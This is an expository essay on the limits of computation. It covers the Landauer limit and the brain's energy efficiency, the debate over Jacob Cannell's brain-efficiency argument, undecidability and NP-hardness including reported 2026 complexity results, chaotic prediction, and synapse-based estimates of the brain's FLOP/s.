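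In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a machine resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. The cell's two possible states have become one. But the basic laws of physics never merge two states of the world into one, so the difference between the cell's original states must end up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Their entropy rises by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, erasing the bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit.

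At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 joules, or about 3 × 10^-21. The brain uses about 20 watts, which is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Divided among 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is between 7 million and 70 million erasures per synapse per second, although a typical synapse passes on a signal only about once a second or less.

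How wasteful this makes the brain depends on what its operations are. If it performs 10^15 multiplications per second, each of two eight-bit numbers, and each multiplication erases no more than its 16 input bits, the minimum power is about 50 microwatts, and the brain uses some 400,000 times as much. If each of the 10^15 operations is instead a full FLOP, made up of 100,000 logical operations that each erase one bit, the minimum rises to 0.3 watts, and the brain uses less than 70 times as much.

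Some researchers have gone much further in this direction. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts a logical operation each time a single proton moves within the proteins that let ions through a neuron's membrane. By that count, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, performs 1.2 × 10^21 operations per second and works at the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated groups of model neurons arranged on spheres and counted the repeating voltage patterns that the groups could produce. They scaled their results up to a whole brain and estimated that it performs 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s while using only 1.26 times as much power as the Landauer limit requires.

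Neither estimate is a convincing measure of useful work. A warm bath also contains a huge number of molecular events, and nobody has shown that human thinking depends on the movement of each proton. Ma and Guo's method gives the brain a storage capacity about 75,000 times Tegmark's estimate because it counts patterns a network could produce, whether or not a brain stores anything in them.

Measurements of signals give a very different result. *Brain activity and cognition* describes work by Simon Laughlin and colleagues showing that a blowfly's visual cells use about 5 × 10^-14 joules to convey one bit. That is about 17 million times the Landauer limit. The figure varies with cell type and brain region, so it can't be applied directly to human thought, but it is at least based on information that the animal uses.

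There are also reasons why no practical device works at the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, pointed out that Landauer's formula covers a simple case, with two equally likely states and a single source of heat, and that other cases need other formulas. Erasing a bit with close to the minimum energy also takes time, because the system has to change slowly enough to stay near equilibrium. *Designing the Optimal Bit* (2017) gives this as part of the reason why cells and manufactured devices, which have to work quickly, don't come near the limit. Having to store a bit reliably for a long time may also increase the energy needed.

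### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when information is lost. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, so physics sets no minimum on the heat it produces.

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation. His method runs a program while keeping all the intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards. This restores the intermediate memory to its starting state,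 so the machine never has to erase it.

In principle, then, a reversible computer has no minimum energy per operation, and 20 watts could support far more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second. In practice, the intermediate results take up memory and the backward run takes time. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* describes several decades of work on trading memory against time. Noise is another difficulty, because errors build up in a reversible circuit until something corrects them, and correcting them erases information. An ordinary circuit restores its signals to clean 0s and 1s at every step. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones, but not a reversible computer that competes with ordinary machines. As far as anyone knows, the brain does not compute reversibly to any important extent.

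### Levy and Calvert's energy audit

How far the brain falls below the physical limits may depend on what counts as an operation, so it makes sense to first define what a neuron computes. Levy and Calvert did this for the human cortex in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021). A cortical neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses until the total crosses a threshold, and then it fires. They treated this addition as computation and the electrical pulse that follows as communication. The pulse travels down a fibre to other neurons and makes the fibre's far ends release chemical transmitters.

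They then divided up the cortex's consumption of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. The usual figure of 20 watts is the energy in the glucose that reaches the whole brain. Cells lose some of that energy in turning glucose into ATP, and the rest of the brain and cell upkeep use another large share. That left 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 35 times as much, 3.5 watts, for long-distance communication.

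These figures are uncertain. A year earlier, Levy and Calvert's draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), had given 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. The model passed one modest test when Levy and Calvert used it to predict in two ways how many synaptic signals it takes to make a neuron fire, and got similar answers, 2,500 and 2,000.

They also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and the draft gave each an information rate of a little over 7 bits per second. Dividing 0.1 watts by their combined rate gives nearly 10^-12 joules per bit, or about 300 million times the Landauer limit.

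That number compares the energy a neuron spends with the few bits it outputs, although the neuron has to combine a couple of thousand incoming signals to produce them. A device that did the same job by conventional means would also have to spend energy combining the inputs, so the gap doesn't show that an engineer could replace each neuron with something 10^8 times more efficient.

Levy's earlier work shows how much the definition matters. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) also began with a gap of more than 10^8. They then separated the energy used to move signals around inside a neuron from the energy used to compute with them, and attributed 99.998% of the total to moving signals. On this basis, they predicted that one aspect of the computation would run close to the physical limit.

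Computers have the same imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a chip needs about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers, but about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. How efficient a brain or a computer could be therefore depends on whether moving information must take so much energy. This question became one of the main points in a long argument about the brain.

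### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

In 2021, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit on efficiency. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. The difference mattered to Cannell because hardware could keep improving long after machines matched the brain if the brain wastes a factor of a million, but most of the improvement would already have happened by then if it wastes very little.

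Cannell's estimate has three parts, and he gives the energies in electronvolts. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, and the Landauer limit is a little under 0.02 electronvolts.

Cannell reasoned that a bit must be reliable to be useful. Heat jostles the parts of a computer, and a bit protected by an energy barrier of 0.02 electronvolts would flip almost at random. With a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts, an error occurs about once in a hundred attempts. At 1 electronvolt, errors are rare enough for a large computer to run, so Cannell took that as the realistic energy requirement for a bit, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

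He then treated a wire, or a nerve fibre, as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses the same energy to pass the bit to the next. Sending 10 bits per second along all the brain's fibres would then take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable.

The remaining energy use was in the synapses. Cannell assumed that a synapse lets charged particles through to multiply an incoming signal by a stored strength. The number of particles fluctuates randomly by roughly its square root, so 100,000 particles would vary by about 300. This allows about 300 distinguishable levels, or about eight bits of precision. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, all the brain's synapses together would need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell took the brain's actual power as about 10 watts, so he concluded that there was not much energy left to save.

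### Where his critics disagree

A pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, disputed each part in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). On reliability, DaemonicSigil objected that although a high barrier protects a bit, the machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, much as lowering a weight can return the work of lifting it. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, even if the erasure almost never fails.

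DaemonicSigil was right about the physics. In *Refining Landauer's Stack*, Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) showed that the energy needed to erase a bit grows without limit as errors become rarer, but only if the machine's controls follow a sequence that is the same forwards and backwards in time. They recommended developing sequences without that symmetry. Michael Frank, an engineer whom Cannell had cited for the 1 electronvolt figure, commented on DaemonicSigil's follow-up post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. He explained that his earlier comment, the one under discussion, described conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding its signal energy. He wrote that better methods exist in theory, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls.

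The disagreement about synapses is similar. DaemonicSigil pointed out that physics does not require multiplication to be analogue. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally requires erasing at most the 16 input bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. The arithmetic is correct, but a machine could reach that minimum only if every step inside the multiplier were reversible. Cannell replied that a real digital multiplier contains many switches and the wires between them. If it has a few thousand switches and each wastes an electronvolt, it uses about as much energy as the synapse.

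Another critic thought the result implausible because a single signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell has to pump back afterwards. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than handle one bit, since it also stores a strength and adjusts it through learning. His argument about random fluctuations explains why an analogue synapse would need so many particles. But it shows only that the brain makes good use of noisy analogue parts, which other machines do not have to use.

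Cannell's case was weakest on wires. DaemonicSigil observed that moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and even the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), explained why real chips use so much more. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but less than 1 millivolt is enough to send a clear signal along a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage nearly 1,000 times higher than necessary loses nearly a million times more energy than necessary.

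Byrnes also rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles, because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises everywhere at practically the same time. The bit is not copied from tile to tile, so there is nothing to erase along the way. He described several devices that might let chips use lower voltages, including tiny mechanical switches and voltage converters, and thought at least some faced no fundamental obstacle. He was much less sure that anyone could manufacture them by the billion.

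One critic calculated that an off-the-shelf coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This is far below Cannell's figures of about 100 for semi-reliable signalling at 1 volt and about 10 at a tenth of a volt with complex error correction. Cannell answered that such a cable is efficient because it is much thicker than a wire on a chip, and he regretted having called his figure fundamental. He had meant a trade-off between size and energy, which is a reasonable engineering claim but much weaker than a fundamental limit.

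Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's argument persuasive enough to give a talk on it, and later offered a prize for checking it, which drew more than a hundred comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he called himself a layman and said he had become "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He agrees with Byrnes and Frank, though his opinion carries less weight than their arguments.

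Cannell had meanwhile explained that he meant only "conventional non-exotic irreversible computers", the kind that people know how to build, so he and DaemonicSigil disagree about physics less than it appeared. The brain is not close to the thermodynamic limits, but it may be fairly close to the best that irreversible parts could do on the same 10 or 20 watts. Cannell's figure for wires is too doubtful to establish this.

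### Why a machine need not share the brain's limits

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional machine of the brain's size and power could do much better, a machine can be larger and use more power.

The brain's power comes from food, whereas a machine can use as much power as its owner will pay for. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but takes about 20% of its energy, and it has little of that energy to spare. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), a team led by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest.

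The electricity would be affordable even if the machine were very inefficient. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Byrnes considered an AI with roughly human ability that used 1,000 times the brain's power. That is about 20 kilowatts, which costs two or three dollars an hour at ordinary prices, well below the minimum wage where he lived. Cannell replied that energy would still matter for robots, which must carry their supply, and that all the power the world produces would run only about 250 million such machines. These constraints limit how many machines there could be and where they could go, but they don't prevent a single one from using far more power than a brain.

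The body also limits the brain's size and cooling. A human head has to fit through the birth canal and be light enough to carry, and the brain has to lose its heat to blood that is only slightly cooler. Byrnes noted that even living brain tissue could do better in a tank, where it could grow far larger and be cooled by liquid just above freezing. Nobody has grown such a brain, but it would not need more efficient neurons.

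A larger machine has to send its signals further, but signals travel much faster in wires than in the brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. A signal in a wire travels at about half the speed of light and would cover more than 200 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a large building could therefore exchange signals between its furthest parts much more quickly than a brain does.

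Cannell estimated that an artificial brain as efficient as the real one would use 10 watts at the brain's top speed of about 1,000 steps per second. Power rises in proportion to speed, so it would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. The fastest version is impractical. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so the machine would have to stay about as small as a brain, and 10 megawatts in that space would make it hotter than the surface of the Sun.

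The middle version avoids this problem. A signal could cross 150 metres in a millionth of a second, so the machine could be spread out enough to cool its 10 kilowatts, about the heat of a few electric kettles. If it ran a program equivalent to a human mind, it would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Nobody knows how to build this machine, and Cannell assumes that the program exists. But the machine would not need reversible computing, or better energy efficiency than he thought the brain already had.

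## Mathematical limits that more computation does not remove

A computer with far more energy and memory than a brain would still be unable to answer some questions. Mathematicians have proved that no program can answer certain questions in every case, and they suspect that many others would take any machine impractically long. Some questions also depend on facts about the world that calculation cannot supply. None of these limits affects the 2014 claim that particles could be arranged to out-compute the human brain.

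### The halting problem

Some programs finish, and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which will happen. Turing's work of 1936 showed that no program can do this in every case. The usual proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a program H can examine any program and any input, and always correctly report whether that program would halt on that input.
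2. Write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If H reports that it would halt, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that it would run forever, D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D runs forever, and if H reports that D runs forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

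The proof does not depend on how fast H runs or how much memory it has, so better hardware does not help. Deutsch's quantum computer would not help either, because it can compute only the functions that Turing's machine can.

A program like H would be very useful. For example, someone could write a short program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and use H to check whether it ever halts. It never does, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that. In the 1950s Henry Rice extended the impossibility result to almost every question about a program's output. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists this kind of limit, called undecidability, alongside related results about whether people can predict, explain or contain advanced AI.

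The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but programmers often prove that a particular program halts. A checker that can return "don't know" can be right every time it gives a definite answer. The theorem implies only that it can't give one for every program.

Real computers also have limited memory, which makes their halting problem solvable in principle. A machine with a fixed number of bits has a fixed number of states, so it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. But a program with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, far too many to step through even for Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Many practical problems likewise have a method that is certain to work but would take too long to finish.

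### Searches that grow exponentially

Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests under a list of conditions, such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "do not invite both Bob and Carla". Finding a guest list that meets all the conditions is an example of the satisfiability problem, or SAT, with each guest as a yes-or-no variable. Checking a proposed list is quick, but finding one that works may be much harder. The most direct method, brute-force search, is to try every list. Each extra guest doubles the number of lists, so n guests give 2^n lists.

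The table gives the largest number of guests for which a searcher could try every list within a day. The last two rows are based on Lloyd's physical limits and the very generous assumption that a single logical operation can check a whole list.

| Searcher | Lists checked per second | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| A person who never sleeps | 1 | 16 |
| A computer | 10^9 | 46 |
| A computer a million times faster | 10^15 | 66 |
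| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 149 |
| One kilogram turned entirely into energy | 5 × 10^50 | 184 |

Each additional guest doubles the work, and a million is about 2^20, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more guests. If the work grew with the square of the number of guests instead, the same machine could handle 1,000 times as many.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* defines the class P as the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than n^k for some constant k. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that any problem in NP can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, as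 are many problems in scheduling, packing and route planning.

Some problems have algorithms that are faster than brute force. In the Subset Sum problem, the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The best algorithms take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers, so a computer a million times faster can handle about 40 more numbers in the same time, compared with about 20 more using brute force. For the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, the best algorithms take roughly 2^n steps, so the same speed-up adds about 20 cities.

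Until recently, many theorists thought that satisfiability also had to take exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the version in which each condition involves three variables. They conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI proved this false, and Anthropic soon released its own proof. Lance Fortnow explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm's running time has an exponent proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had found an elementary proof, which Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

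The discovery does not help with any search that people want to carry out. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit. Fortnow noted that the algorithm offers nothing new for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman, because rewriting those problems as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

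### P versus NP and the results of late 2026

If P equalled NP, a computer could solve every NP problem in polynomial time, although the polynomial might be too large to be practical. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, so any claim that an NP-hard problem is slow to solve depends on the answer.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for the common belief that satisfiability has no fast algorithm. Many people have tried and failed to find one, and finding one would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Neither reason is a proof, and the failed attempts now look like weaker evidence than they did, because two companies found a way around the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same week after nobody had done so for 27 years.

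In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways to combine the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. A shortcut gives the determinant without working out every product. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, at least among methods that use only addition and multiplication.

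This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it applies only to computations that add and multiply numbers, and ordinary computers can do more than that. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that the result gives no technique for handling the full power of computation, and he called P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine".

Another result of late 2026 concerns approximate answers, which are useful when the best solution is too hard to find. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to approximate the best solution more closely than a certain threshold.

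In a simple kind of unique game, each player chooses a digit from 0 to 9, and each rule fixes the difference between two players' digits. For example, Bob's digit might have to be three more than Ann's, counting from 9 back round to 0. The game is called unique because once Ann has chosen, the rule leaves Bob only one choice. If all the rules can be obeyed at once, it is easy to find the digits by choosing one for Ann and following the rules from player to player. If a few rules have to be broken, this method fails because nobody knows which ones to break. Khot conjectured that, with enough values to choose from, it is NP-hard to tell games in which players can obey nearly all the rules from games in which they can obey hardly any.

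OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique, semidefinite programming, does.

Max Cut, a well-known example, is the problem of dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning members by coin toss cuts half the links on average. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage has now been proved NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI had also proved the Max Cut result directly, without going through unique games.

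The proof therefore rules out a workaround that many people had hoped would remain possible. It does not make the barrier itself any more certain, because a proof that P equals NP would remove both the exact and approximate versions. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of OpenAI's October results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer.

### Why hard problems often have easy cases

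NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem for every input, but the inputs people care about may all be easy. For example, each dinner condition above involves only two guests, and satisfiability with only two variables per condition has a fast algorithm.

Practical programs for satisfiability take advantage of this. The leading method is conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, then guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which guesses caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination throughout the search, which can eliminate an enormous number of possibilities. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of variables or more, although trying every combination would be infeasible with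 just a hundred. The programs can still get stuck on much smaller problems that lack helpful structure.

Fortnow expects these programs to remain better in practice than anything based on the new algorithm for 3-SAT. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that "we are running out of examples of real-world problems" that need P = NP. "Optiland" is his name for a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP but still has secure codes. He made an exception for codebreaking, where the people setting the problem want it to be hard. Many online encryption systems work because it is hard to find the prime factors of large numbers, and their designers choose numbers with no known weakness.

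A proof that a problem is NP-hard is poor evidence that an AI will fail at a practical task. A delivery company, for example, needs good routes through real cities, not the shortest possible route through every conceivable set of cities. A better method may find those good routes even where a million times more hardware would make little difference.

### Predicting chaotic systems

Computation cannot make up for missing information either. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. Within a couple of simulated months, the new weather no longer resembled the original, because small differences in the starting state of a chaotic system grow exponentially.

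If errors double every T days, an initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/T) after t days. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size E, after T × log2(E/e) days. Extending the forecast by T days therefore requires halving the initial error. If errors double every two days, forecasting 20 days further requires initial data about 1,000 times as accurate, and forecasting 40 days further requires data about a million times as accurate.

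The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. Lorenz concluded that detailed forecasts might be impossible beyond a few weeks, however good the instruments.

The motion of the planets is chaotic too, but it takes longer to become unpredictable. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in their calculated positions grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would become 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. A faster computer would finish the calculation sooner, but with the same error.

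A superhuman AI could still make better forecasts than people, because current models are imperfect and instruments miss a great deal. It could also predict averages, such as how much warmer July will be than January, without predicting the weather on any particular day. Often it would not need a long forecast. A controller that measures an aircraft's position hundreds of times per second can keep it steady by correcting each small error before it grows, even though nobody could predict the gusts an hour ahead.

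### Questions that need experiments

If two theories both fit everything anyone has observed, no calculation based on those observations can determine which is true. Someone has to make an observation for which the theories predict different results, and that can take time. For example, doctors have to follow patients for five years to find out directly whether a drug reduces deaths over that period.

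An AI might shorten the wait by noticing that old data already contain the answer, by choosing one experiment that replaces ten, or by simulating the outcome where scientists already know the relevant laws well enough. Researchers can also run many trials at once. For example, theory suggested that the average proton might last more than 10^30 years, but physicists could test whether protons decay without waiting that long. They filled a huge tank with water and watched for any one of its protons to decay. The Japanese detector Super-Kamiokande monitors nearly 10^34 protons.

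Observing many protons for a short time can replace observing a few for a long time because a proton is equally likely to decay at any moment, but this method fails for processes whose stages must happen in order. Following 5,000 patients for one year gives as many patient-years of data as following 1,000 for five, but it cannot reveal a side effect that appears only in the fourth year. A chemical marker in the blood might give an early warning, but researchers would first need evidence that it predicts the side effect, which may itself take years to collect.

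A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person will not necessarily do science a million times faster. If calculation takes up nine-tenths of a project and waiting for physical processes takes up the rest, eliminating the calculation makes the project only ten times as fast. The gain could be far larger in mathematics, where a proof requires no such waiting.

### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human-like?

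The limits described so far apply to particular questions. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove a much broader one, that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It concludes that any AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys".

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from data. She can draw examples at will, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to new situations as a person might. The program only has to do better than random guessing, by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex, and her method only has to find such a program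 some of the time. The researchers reasoned that if the task is intractable even under these generous conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

The proof relates her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could apply it to the examples and test the program it produced. She would conclude that the labels were predictable if the program beat chance, and that they probably were not if repeated attempts failed. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Work by the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 indicates that this problem is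 NP-hard, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no such learning method exists.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified a gap in the argument. The examples in the informal account come from human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer could generate efficiently. Human behaviour is a very special source. For instance, the moves people make in chess obey the rules, and the images people see have edges, surfaces and objects. A method could learn from such data and still fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

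Guerzhoy illustrated the gap by noting that the same proof would apply if Dr Ingenia wanted to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below a certain value, which is trivially easy. It would also apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. Because the proof would imply that both tasks are intractable, it cannot reliably show which tasks are intractable.

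The limit that remains from the theorem is that no efficient method can learn everything an efficient program can compute. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made a similar point in 1984. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody expects a learner to recover the rule from examples. Engineers avoid the problem by using methods suited to their data. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, look for the same small patterns across a whole image, which works well for photographs but would be useless for hash functions.

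One possible defence is that people can follow any procedure, including a hash function, so human behaviour must contain examples that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy answered that people need pen and paper for such procedures. Learning is much easier if the data include their written steps, and without those steps the task is unnatural, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret key. Somebody has also described most of the procedures people follow, and a learner could read those descriptions.

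Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, although, as he acknowledged, it does not prove that such learning is tractable. The theorem also sets a low standard for success, and language models predict what people write far better than chance, which counts against applying the theorem to real AI. A defender could reply that the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no finite set of successes can refute it. But then the theorem could not rule out any particular machine either.

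### Why these limits are not at the human level

All the established limits also apply to people. Unless Penrose is right that mathematicians can do things no algorithm can, nobody can solve the halting problem in general. There is no evidence that people can solve large NP-hard problems quickly, and the person in the table above ran out of time at 16 guests. Errors grow in human weather forecasts as they do in computer forecasts, and doctors have to wait to see how their patients respond to treatment.

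People and machines can differ greatly in ability even when the same mathematical limit applies to both, as in chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever the answer to P versus NP. No one has computed perfect play from the starting position on the ordinary board, and computers may never be able to. Chess programs have nevertheless beaten the best human players for decades.

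## How synapse counts are turned into computer speeds

People who say a supercomputer is as fast as a human brain usually rely on an estimate that multiplies three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how many signals each synapse receives per second, and how many arithmetic operations it takes to represent one signal. Most published estimates lie between about 10^12 and 10^21 FLOP/s, a billionfold range. Most of the disagreement is about the number of signals per second and the number of operations per signal.

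Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough treatment of the question. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He warned that they were not a representative sample, and that those willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Counting neurons and synapses

The number of neurons is the best-established input. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported counts from the brains of four men. They dissolved the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. The average was 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion.

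Synapses are much harder to count than neurons. They start to decay soon after death, and they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. Researchers count them in tiny samples and scale up. Most estimates give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.

Steven Byrnes (2023) argued for the lower end in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas). He traced the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several numbers. He also pointed out that neurons with thousands of synapses are not typical of the whole brain.

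Figures collected by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) support this. About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells, tiny cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. They receive only about 15 synapses each, or less than 10^12 in total. The cerebellum's 100 million Purkinje cells have perhaps 100,000 each, which adds 10^13. The cortex's 16 billion neurons have 5,000 to 15,000 each, which adds roughly 10^14 to 2 × 10^14. By these figures, the total is much nearer 10^14 than 10^15.

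### How often a synapse receives a signal

Early estimates often assumed that neurons fire 100 or more times per second on average. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy for all of them to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex fired just 1.8 times per second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 times per second, they would use more than the whole body does. He estimated that they actually fire 0.16 times per second on average.

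Electrode recordings tend to give higher firing rates, probably because they are more likely to pick up cells that fire often. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy evidence and used a range of 0.1 to 1 signal per second.

### Multiplying the numbers

In the simplest account, a synapse performs one operation per signal. Each signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent this by adding one stored number to a running total. Counting that addition as a standard FLOP allows for 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the eight bits Carlsmith guessed would be enough.

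A real synapse's channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds, so the voltage follows a curve instead of jumping. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for that curve. Carlsmith allowed 100 FLOPs per signal in his high case, to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and leave room for things he might have missed.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
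| FLOPs per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The high case is 10,000 times the low one. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for a factor of 10, and the operations per signal account for a factor of 100.
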